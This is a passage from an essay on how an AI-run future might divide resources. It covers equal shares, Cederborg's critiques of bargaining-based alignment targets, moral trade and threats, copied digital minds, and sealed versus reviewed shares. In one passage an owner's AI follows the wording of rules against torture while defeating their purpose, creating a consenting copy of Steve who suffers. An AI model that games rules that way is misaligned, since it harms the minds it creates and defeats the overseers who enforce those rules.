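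A better rule would tax everyone but let each person choose which public project gets their contribution. A Green convert would then bring in 1 unit in total, split between her own share and the fund, so recruiting her for 3 units would always use more than it brought in, however large the fund was. The conditional rule described earlier goes further by sending each person's contribution to the option with the most support among those they like. If Greens like forests and libraries, and Blues like observatories and libraries, the whole fund goes to libraries, and 11 more Greens would not change that.

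This works only if people admit to liking libraries. Greens who value forests a hundred times as much could claim to dislike libraries, and their contributions would go to forests. The proof that people gain nothing by lying under the conditional rule assumes that they either like an option or don't, with nothing in between. But people like moral public goods much less than their own projects, so they would be most tempted to lie where the fund was most needed.

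A shared goal may also be a bad one. Forethought mentions people who might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave huge regions of space as nature reserves that it considers worthless. It expects the harm from such cases to be smaller than the good from joint funding, because most people's values do not directly oppose one another's. People may prefer to fund goods that benefit only their own group. A nationalist who values national benefit a hundred times as much as universal benefit would rather join a billion compatriots in funding national goods than join ten billion people in funding universal ones.

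### Cruelty inside a share

Taxes and votes can stop people from doing something terrible, but separate shares remove much of that power. Suppose 0.1 percent of people want to torture copies of a politician they hate, and 95 percent strongly want nobody to do this. Majority rule would prevent it. If everyone instead got an equal share of two and a half galaxies, the 0.1 percent would have 20 million galaxies in which to do it. Violent video games whose characters might be conscious raise the same problem less obviously, because the games' owners might sincerely deny hurting anyone.

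Replacing the shares with a bargain could make matters worse, depending on what happens if the parties disagree. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) examines Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which a delegate represents each person. The delegates have to negotiate as if a random draw would settle the vote, although it never does. This is meant to protect minorities, since even a small group would have some chance of winning, so the others must offer it something. Cederborg points out that this rule gives the most bargaining power to people who want to do the most harm.

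His example is a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get a better offer, and the heretics' delegates will accept a certain but lesser punishment to avoid even a small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can devise something far worse.

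Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and added a numerical example to Arbital's page on CEV. One percent of people would like to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Let heaven be worth 1 to an ordinary person and an empty universe 0, so that hell is worth −100. If the other 99 percent would all choose heaven, the random draw is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

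An ordinary person would therefore rather have an empty universe than take part in the draw. The 1 percent could demand every resource in return for keeping the others out of hell, and the others would do better to agree. If hell were only 10 times as bad as heaven is good, the draw would be worth 0.89, and the group could extract at most about a tenth of the future's value. If hell were 1,000 times as bad, the draw would be worth −9.01, and ordinary people would accept even a future worse than an empty universe to avoid it. How much the group got would depend on the bargaining rule, but the disagreement point gives everyone else almost no protection. Yudkowsky considered this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

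The obvious repairs also have problems. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) considers letting delegates vote only for plans that make nobody worse off than they would otherwise be. Among billions of people, he argues, somebody will object to every plan, including a plan to do nothing, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on. Removing the random draw would take away the fanatics' leverage, but then any firm majority of 51 percent could do whatever it liked to the other 49 percent, even if it hardly cared about the result.

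### When equal shares have the same flaw

For someone who cares equally about happiness and suffering wherever they occur, owning 1 percent of the universe for certain is much the same as having a 1 percent chance of owning it all. By that standard, dividing resources equally is not much safer than a random draw, even though it keeps the fanatics from ever controlling everything. For example, a society of 100 people might include one cruel person and give everyone one unit of resources. If the other 99 each use their unit to create 1 point of happiness, and he uses his to create 100 points of suffering, the total is −1, or −0.01 per unit, the same as in Yudkowsky's example. The 99 could again prefer to give him everything they own, if he would use it harmlessly.

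This flaw doesn't affect people who care only about their own lives. A random dictator could put them in hell, but the cruel shareholder can torment only the minds he creates. People who care a little about distant suffering fall in between. If they gave the suffering in his share a tenth of its full weight, it would make the outcome 0.1 worse for them on the scale where heaven is worth 1, so he could not demand anything close to the whole future. Equal shares are therefore dangerous in this way when many people care a great deal about what happens in other shares, suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than happiness, and no law prevents an owner from producing suffering.

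Kosoy thought most people care little about distant events. If she is right, few of them would give up much of their shares to stop the cruel shareholder. Their reluctance would protect their own resources, but it would not help the minds he was torturing.

### Laws that cover every share

Defenders of equal shares can accept some general laws, just as defenders of private property accept that owning a house does not entitle anyone to commit murder in it. A law against creating minds in order to torture them would prevent the worst cases without restricting what else people do with their galaxies. It would also stop the cruel shareholder from charging people for a promise not to torture such minds, since he would be unable to do so anyway.

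The danger depends on who can add to the list. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, warns that a majority might ban things that it values little but a minority values highly. If the majority could pass any law about the use of shares, it would in effect control all 100 units in the toy society, and 11 converts would again be worth 100 units. A short list that was very hard to change would leave much less to fight over, though factions would still argue about what belonged on it before the AI started. Vegans would want to include animal farms, and opponents of wild-animal suffering would want to include the forests the Greens plan to grow.

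Even a good list of rules might not stop a determined AI. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* suggests giving everyone a separate utopia with an AI advocate that works for its owner, under rules that forbid torture and require every new mind to consent to its creation. In a comment on it, Cederborg imagined an owner named Bob who wishes nobody harm but wants an ethical AI to build his utopia. Bob believes an ethical AI must punish heretics, including a man named Steve. Bob's AI cannot touch Steve, but it can design a version of him who feels morally obliged to exist, gladly consents, and then suffers terribly because of how his own mind works. Nobody tortures this copy, so the AI breaks no rule. Steve regards the copy as a version of himself and is horrified.

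Another commenter replied that this would be a problem only if the owners' AIs were far more powerful than the AIs that enforce the rules, and saw no reason why they would be. That addresses the worry that Bob's AI might hide what it was doing, but it does not help much if the rules let the AI act openly. The enforcers would need authority to stop actions that followed a rule's wording but defeated its purpose, and they would then be deciding what people could do with their shares. Factions would want to influence the enforcers' values as much as they had wanted to influence the law.

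### A say over what others want for you

Under Cederborg's own remedy, the AI would ignore a preference about another person unless the preference showed concern for that person's wellbeing or that person agreed that the AI should take it into account. The fanatics could then no longer vote to punish the heretics, and the heretics would have no reason to offer them anything.

Cederborg's rule would also protect the hated man whom Nash bargaining failed to protect from his 99 enemies. The AI would disregard their wish to see him suffer, because the wish doesn't come from concern for him and he wouldn't accept it. Kosoy's first round of bargaining protects him too, but it leaves out kind wishes about other people as well as cruel ones, whereas Cederborg's rule would count a mother's hopes for her son from the start.

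Much depends on what counts as concern. A missionary who wants to force her faith on Steve to save his soul and a fanatic who believes that punishment purifies may both care about him sincerely. Cederborg argues that any common-sense reading of the terms would exclude the fanatics' threat. It probably would exclude eternal torture, but much coercion is well meant and might not be excluded. If the AI judged wellbeing by Steve's own standards, the missionary's wish would not count as concern, so she would gain something by changing his standards.

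The rule also protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults. Suppose a shareholder wants to create minds that suffer and has no interest in Steve. Steve may hate this, but he has no say because the wish isn't about him. The minds would need a say, but they don't exist when the shareholder decides. Cederborg's rule works well against people who want to hurt their neighbours but does little to stop people from creating their own victims, so a law would still have to deal with that.

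### Paying people to stop

Owners could instead bargain with one another for better behaviour. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) describes exchanges in which people with opposed beliefs make commitments that benefit both, and suggests that even opponents and defenders of abortion could find such deals. In an everyday example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved.

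Moorhouse and MacAskill, like Tomasik, expect trade to achieve a great deal when groups want different things. Some people may want resources near the Sun, or want them soon, while others are happy to take distant galaxies or wait. A commenter on *In Defense of ASI Socialism* suggested that if people could sell their claims on space, as in *AI 2040*, those who care about the long-term future could buy most of the stars and galaxies. Someone who wanted distant galaxies for something cruel could buy them too.

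People can also use the same resources to satisfy two views at once. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they can build a society whose members are blissful and wise. But Forethought points out that such a deal can at most double what two equal groups would achieve separately. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred groups would have to find something nearly ideal by everybody's standards. Similar groups may gain least. People who worship different gods agree that worship matters, but they cannot build a temple that counts fully as worship of both, and each might make a better deal with an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore expect little from trade between groups that value every additional unit of resources equally and have very particular ideas about how to use it.

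Trade might stop the 0.1 percent who want to torture copies of a politician, but it would probably require a tax, and somebody would have to control that tax. Doubling their 20 million galaxies in return for a promise to stop would take only about 0.1 percent of what everyone else owns. Split among the 95 percent who object, that is less than three thousandths of a galaxy each. But stopping the torture is itself a moral public good, so every objector would rather let the others contribute.

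Compensating people for refraining also rewards them for wanting terrible things. Each of the would-be torturers would receive two and a half extra galaxies, so others would have a reason to claim the same desire. An AI that could read minds would catch people who lied about having the desire, but not those who had deliberately acquired it. If a tenth of humanity qualified, they would receive two billion extra galaxies in total. A cruel movement could also attract recruits by advertising the compensation. Limiting compensation to people who had the desire before a fixed date would remove the incentive to acquire it, but would still reward those people for their cruelty.

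People can exploit the same willingness to give up resources by threatening to do something they have no sincere desire to do. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. She can commit herself to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources for projects he considers worthless. Whether he agrees or refuses, he would probably prefer that Alice had never existed. Trade over recycling and litter leaves both sides better off than if they had never met, whereas accepting Alice's offer leaves Bob better off only than if she carried out her threat.

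Secure shares give people like Alice more opportunities to make threats. Under majority rule, a small faction has few resources with which to threaten anyone, but an owner whose galaxies nobody can confiscate always has the means to carry out a threat. Generous people are less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. Joint funding may add to the problem, because a group that can pool its money is a more rewarding target.

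Some owners would carry out their threats, if only to be believed the next time. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a small fraction of resources used in this way could destroy most of the future's value, if suffering matters more than happiness or takes fewer resources to produce. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up other things of value. A law could forbid threats and let the AI block any that people tried to carry out, but it would have to distinguish Alice from a farmer who really wants to keep animals and would stop for a fair price. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

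## Newcomers, copies and changes of mind

Even a legal system that lasted would mostly govern people who are not alive yet. If an AI divides everything among the people alive in a given year, somebody has to decide what later arrivals get and what happens to a share when its holder's beliefs change.

### Three rules for new people

Suppose the Greens in the toy society have 20 children, and the AI then divides the 100 units equally again. There are now 60 Greens and 60 Blues, so the Greens' total rises from 40 units to 50 without their converting anybody. Each person's share falls from 1 unit to 0.83.

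A new Green is worth less than a convert, who would also have left the Blues. With k newcomers, the Green cause gets this many units:

100 × (40 + k)/(100 + k)

The first newcomer adds 0.59 units to the Greens' share and the twentieth adds 0.42. But the Greens can create as many new people as their resources allow, whereas there are only 60 Blues to convert. Five hundred newcomers would bring the Greens' share to 90 units.

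The Blues would respond by making newcomers too. If making a newcomer uses 0.1 units, the race stops only when each side has 250 members. The Greens then get 50 units but have used 21 on newcomers, which leaves them with 29 instead of their original 40. The Blues end up with 31 instead of 60.

The AI could prevent this race by giving newcomers nothing, but then the people alive on the day of the division would own everything permanently. Or it could have each new person share their creator's resources. The table shows the results if 20 Greens each create one new Green.

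| Rule | Green units | Each new Green | Each creator | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers get an equal share | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Newcomers get nothing | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Newcomers divide their creator's share | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing the creator's share removes the reward for creating people and still gives newcomers a share, but it makes a child's wealth depend on the size of the family. A couple with two children would eventually leave each of them 1 unit, while a couple with six would leave each a third of a unit. If two communities kept to those family sizes and married only among themselves, the great-grandchildren would have 1 unit each in the first community and 1/27 in the second. Inheritance already works like this, but heirs today can also earn wages, which may not be possible if AI does the work. The AI could require creators to give each new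 person enough for a decent life, which would limit how many people anyone could create.

The rule does not change the reward for winning converts. With open shares, a missionary would gain the most by converting only children, because they hold the largest shares.

### Minds that can be copied

A race to raise more children would be slow. But Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider computer programs that have experiences and deserve moral concern. Anyone with enough hardware could copy these programs exactly, so their population could grow as much in part of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries.

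They apply this to a universal basic income. If digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans, the payment has to shrink as they multiply, and it would become too small to keep a human alive long before it became too small to run a digital mind. In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If a human in the toy society needed half a unit to survive, a digital mind would need about 0.004. With equal shares, the humans would be in danger once the population passed 200, but the copies could keep multiplying until it reached 24,000. Paying according to benefit would be even worse for humans, because a sum that bought a human another day might buy a digital mind a year.

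*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper conflates the idea that one digital mind might get more wellbeing out of a resource than any human could with the idea that digital minds might outweigh humans simply because there were so many of them. The distinction matters for fixed shares because an equal share per person protects humans only in the first case. A mind with an enormous capacity for happiness gets no more than anyone else, but a large enough population of digital minds could still outweigh humans.

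Voting has the same problem. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their production or change the rule of one person, one vote. Under majority rule, the 40 Greens could make 21 copies of themselves and take all 100 units.

Shulman and Bostrom test whether restricting copies discriminates against machines by asking what we would do if humans could reproduce the way machines can. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit its use. They might require parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs, or hand out permits by quota. If people could duplicate themselves, each person might have to share one vote with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom think a rule we would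 accept for humans in that position may be acceptable for digital minds too.

Sharing the creator's vote applies the third rule in the table to political power, and it works better than the alternatives against a determined faction. A bond discourages poor creators, but a rich movement can pay it. A quota of one newcomer per person leaves the split at 40 to 60 if everyone uses it, but if only the Greens do, they have 80 people out of 140. The Blues would then have to create people they did not want in order to keep up.

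Having all copies draw on their creator's share also avoids the problem of counting them, since nobody gains by arguing about how many there are. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's list for trying to adapt something like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic categories may no longer apply. If a program runs as a thousand copies in the morning and merges them into one by evening, a head count will depend on the time of day. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities jointly, but a faction could edit its copies until they no longer looked related.

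But creators who can design minds could also use the rule to guard their shares against conversion. Suppose a Green fears that a missionary will convert her. She could make nine copies of herself that are incapable of changing their minds and divide her unit equally among all ten. Nine-tenths of an open share would then be effectively sealed. To keep shares open, the AI would have to restrict the kinds of minds people could create as well as the number.

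Bostrom and Shulman also list minimum amounts that humanity might reasonably claim. A modest version gives every person at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe. If that universe holds 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, each person would get about two million stars, and all eight billion people together would have less than 0.001 percent of the total. A more demanding version leaves about 10 percent under the control of humans now alive, or a quarter of a galaxy each. Either would keep humans from starving however many digital minds there were. Both leave open how to divide the rest, and if each newcomer got an equal part of it, factions would still race to create newcomers.

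### Owners who were here first

Newcomers who got nothing would have to rely on the people who were here first, which Hubinger called a "tyranny of the present". Newcomers could far outnumber the people alive today. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, observe that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would leave humans another 700,000. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, about 90 trillion more people would be born, or more than 11,000 for everyone alive now. Barrett and Schmidt argue that these people's welfare matters as much as ours.

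The commenter who defended equal division against Hubinger saw nothing wrong with present people pursuing their own values, since those values can include concern for people who come later. If there were a good argument for giving future people more, the commenter's AI would understand and act on it, so there was no need to promise them more in advance. Another participant appealed to fairness, arguing that people who didn't know whether they would be born early or late would not agree to give everything to the early. The first commenter declined to reason from that position because people do know they are early, and later people may be so different, perhaps through deliberate modification, that the two groups could not expect to treat each other alike.

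Donations could probably meet newcomers' material needs for life, but newcomers might still never have a say. If a tenth of today's people each gave away a tenth of their share, newcomers would have 200 million galaxies. The givers could attach conditions, though. A rich believer might offer a galaxy to any newcomer who kept the faith, and anyone who stopped believing would have nothing of their own to live on.

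This problem is more acute in Kosoy's scheme, because only people alive when the AI starts up take part in the bargain. A participant in her 2021 discussion supposed that 90 percent of these people wanted to bargain again later and include new people as equals. The other 10 percent would agree only if they kept their own bargaining power each time. The participant feared that repeating this would leave nearly all the power with those who refused to share it, although most people had wanted to share it.

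The fear depends on what newcomers do with the power they receive. Say the 90 sharers in a society of 100 give half their power to newcomers in every round. If all the newcomers share in their turn, the sharing side keeps 90 units forever. Each refuser becomes twice as powerful relative to each sharer with every round, but the refusers as a group never have more than 10 units. Now suppose that a tenth of the newcomers in each round decide to keep what they have been given. The sharing side then loses 5 percent of its power every time:

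90 × 0.95ᵗ

Here t is the number of rounds. After 12 rounds the sharers hold less than half of all power, and after 50 they hold about 7 units.

Kosoy replied that there would be no rounds, because the first bargain would settle everything. The 10 percent would keep their 10 percent share forever, which she thought was acceptable in exchange for their cooperation. She thought any workable alternative would probably have even bigger problems.

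The objector then gave up most of the argument. The first bargain should find any better arrangement that exists, and if the refusers would not accept that arrangement, writing it into the AI beforehand would also lose their support. The objector later said that repetition no longer seemed very important, but was still unsure how the scheme would handle copies of people and minds that merge.

The retreat was reasonable for the original 10 percent, since forcing them to share would mean losing their consent. The sharers could still keep 90 units in circulation by giving power to newcomers on condition that they pass on half of it in the next round. The refusers would have no grounds to object, since the sharers would be giving away their own power. But for as long as the arrangement lasted, the sharers would be binding people who had never agreed to the condition.

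### Whether sealed shares would stop moral learning

People alive today can also bind their future selves. In 1787 twelve men founded a society in London to end the slave trade, and twenty years later Parliament abolished the trade. If an AI had permanently committed everyone's share in 1780 to the views they held then, it would have kept using the shares according to those views even if the campaign had persuaded the whole country.

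The campaigners had moral reasons to speak out and would probably have done so anyway, just as the Swiss evangelicals seek converts without a subsidy. So the worry that sealed shares would remove the motive for making good arguments seems exaggerated. The more serious loss is that a good argument would no longer change how anyone's resources were used.

Let r be the fraction of a share that moves when its holder changes their mind, so r is 1 for an open share and 0 for a sealed one. If three people convince 30 others of a view, the resources behind it grow by 30r units, whether the view is a moral truth they discovered or an attractive lie they invented. Setting r to one half would weaken the missionary and the abolitionist equally. A rule that depends only on how many people hold a view cannot reward spreading the truth without also rewarding spreading the lie. Open shares do at least let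 a persuasive minority gain resources from its first convert onward.

Faction shares have the same drawback. A church that argued badly would lose members but keep its 40 units, and a group with a better idea would have no way to obtain them. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* wondered whether people have ever reasoned well without competitive pressure. The commenter said that today's standards of argument came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. That history is a reason to worry about removing competition, but it doesn't show that conquest is a good test of arguments, because the winning society may have had better weapons rather than better reasoning.

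People who want to keep the future open usually worry about making a mistake permanent. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* uses the hypothetical example of the Romans fixing their morals in place 2,000 years ago. It recommends first making the world safe from immediate destruction, then leaving the larger decisions to a process that lets people keep growing morally. Forethought similarly lists early lock-in as one of the events that could stop later generations from creating a very good future.

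A filter based on how people changed their minds might work better than adjusting r. Bostrom and Shulman suggest one for digital minds, whose earlier states can be saved. The saved version would wake up, see how a later change had turned out, and approve or veto it. With shares, suppose the AI saves a Blue woman's mind in January and she becomes a Green in June. In July the AI wakes the January version and shows her what persuaded the later one. The unit moves to the Greens if she finds the argument good and stays with the Blues if she thinks she was tricked.

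The result would depend heavily on the age of the saved version. A copy from last week might approve any small change, so a patient missionary could lead someone to a different faith in fifty steps and get approval for each one. A copy from twenty years ago would be harder to fool, but it might also veto real moral progress, as a slave trader's younger self might have done. Humans in biological bodies have no saved versions to consult.

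### Dedications meant to last forever

The history of property set aside for fixed purposes gives some idea of how a sealed share would work over time. In 1724 a London merchant, Thomas Betton, left a fortune and directed that part of its income go to ransoming British captives in Turkey and North Africa. A century later there were hardly any captives left, and the money accumulated. The courts redirected it to schools in 1844.

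John Stuart Mill argued in an 1833 essay on church and corporation property that the state should respect the instructions of an endowment's founder during the founder's lifetime, and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could be expected to see ahead. After that, he thought, the state should be free to change them, but not to take away the incomes of people who already depended on the endowment. In an 1869 article he defended endowments because they can pay for teaching and experiments whose value the majority does not yet see. His position supports something between an open share and a sealed one, in which a minority can protect its project from public opinion for a limited time.

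The largest experiment with permanent purposes was the waqf, an Islamic trust that paid for a named service in perpetuity, such as a mosque, school, hospital or public kitchen. *Freedoms Delayed by Timur Kuran review* traces it to officials who wanted to shelter wealth they had gained in the Arab conquests. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, by the economist Timur Kuran (2001), interprets the waqf as a bargain in which owners provided social services in return for security for their property. It became one of the main ways of supplying public goods across the Middle East, without central direction.

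A waqf's manager was supposed to follow the founder's instructions exactly, but Kuran finds that managers often got around them and that the system lost legitimacy as a result. Evading the instructions was also a poor substitute for a corporation's legal freedom to change what it does. In *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* (2013), Kuran adds that waqfs could not respond to political challenges or join lasting coalitions, because their founders had designed each one to provide its own service alone. He argues that this held back democracy in the region for a thousand years.

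That last claim is hard to establish, since European colonisation and American support for friendly rulers are rival explanations. Kuran replies that authoritarian rule in the region is much older than either. His account of how managers broke instructions that no longer made sense is more useful here, because it doesn't depend on what caused dictatorship.

An AI that enforced sealed shares might follow its instructions exactly, and so might avoid the loss of legitimacy that the waqf suffered through cheating. But cheating also kept some waqfs useful, and an AI that carried out Betton's will exactly would still be looking for captives to ransom.

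### Expiry dates and regular reviews

Mill's answer suggests limiting how long shares last. The AI could record everyone's values every 20 years and keep each share fixed until the next recording. A share could then fund a lie for 20 years at most, and a good argument would take effect at the next recording.

Each recording would start a new campaign. If recordings are 20 years apart and a share provides 0.01 units a year, someone who is Green on the recording day brings the Greens 0.2 units before the next one. A campaign that used 0.5 units per convert would be worthwhile only if converts stayed for at least three recordings, but one that used 0.1 would be worthwhile even if they stayed for only one. Shorter terms reduce the gain from each recording. With a recording every five years, it would be 0.05 units, and even the 0.1-unit campaign would use more than it gained on anyone who left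 before the second recording.

If persuasion takes few enough resources, though, shorter terms may not reduce the total waste. In the earlier model where both sides campaign for everyone, they use up half the prize between them. With 100 people and 0.2 units at stake for each, they use up 10 units before every recording, or 50 over a century. They would also use up 50 before a single permanent recording. This assumes that campaigning wins people for only one term. If converts stayed for life, both sides would campaign hardest before the first recording.

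The AI could choose the day by lottery and reveal it only afterwards. Someone a chatbot had persuaded for one month would have a 1 in 240 chance of being Green on the day that counted, so a last-minute campaign would be nearly pointless. There would still be an incentive to make lasting conversions, as there would be if the AI averaged people's values over ten years. The AI could also stagger the recordings by updating a twentieth of the population every year, which would replace one enormous campaign with a small, continuous one.

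Newcomers make reviews riskier. If a review gave an equal share to everyone present that day, a faction with spare hardware could run a million copies of its members in the morning and delete them in the evening. Reviews would have to count newcomers through their creators' shares. Otherwise, factions would race to make copies again at each 20-year review.

An AI could also leave most of the resources undivided at first. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's wish to reverse them. The AI could divide 10 of the 100 units now and the other 90 in a century, when people might understand their own values better. Early converts would bring a faction much less at the first division. But factions would have a hundred years to prepare for the second, when each convert who was still Green would bring the Greens 0.9 units.

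If the holders had to approve each review by vote, those who expected to lose would try to postpone it, as happened with India's frozen seats. An automatic review would be harder to postpone, but it would go ahead even if a lie had spread through the population the month before.
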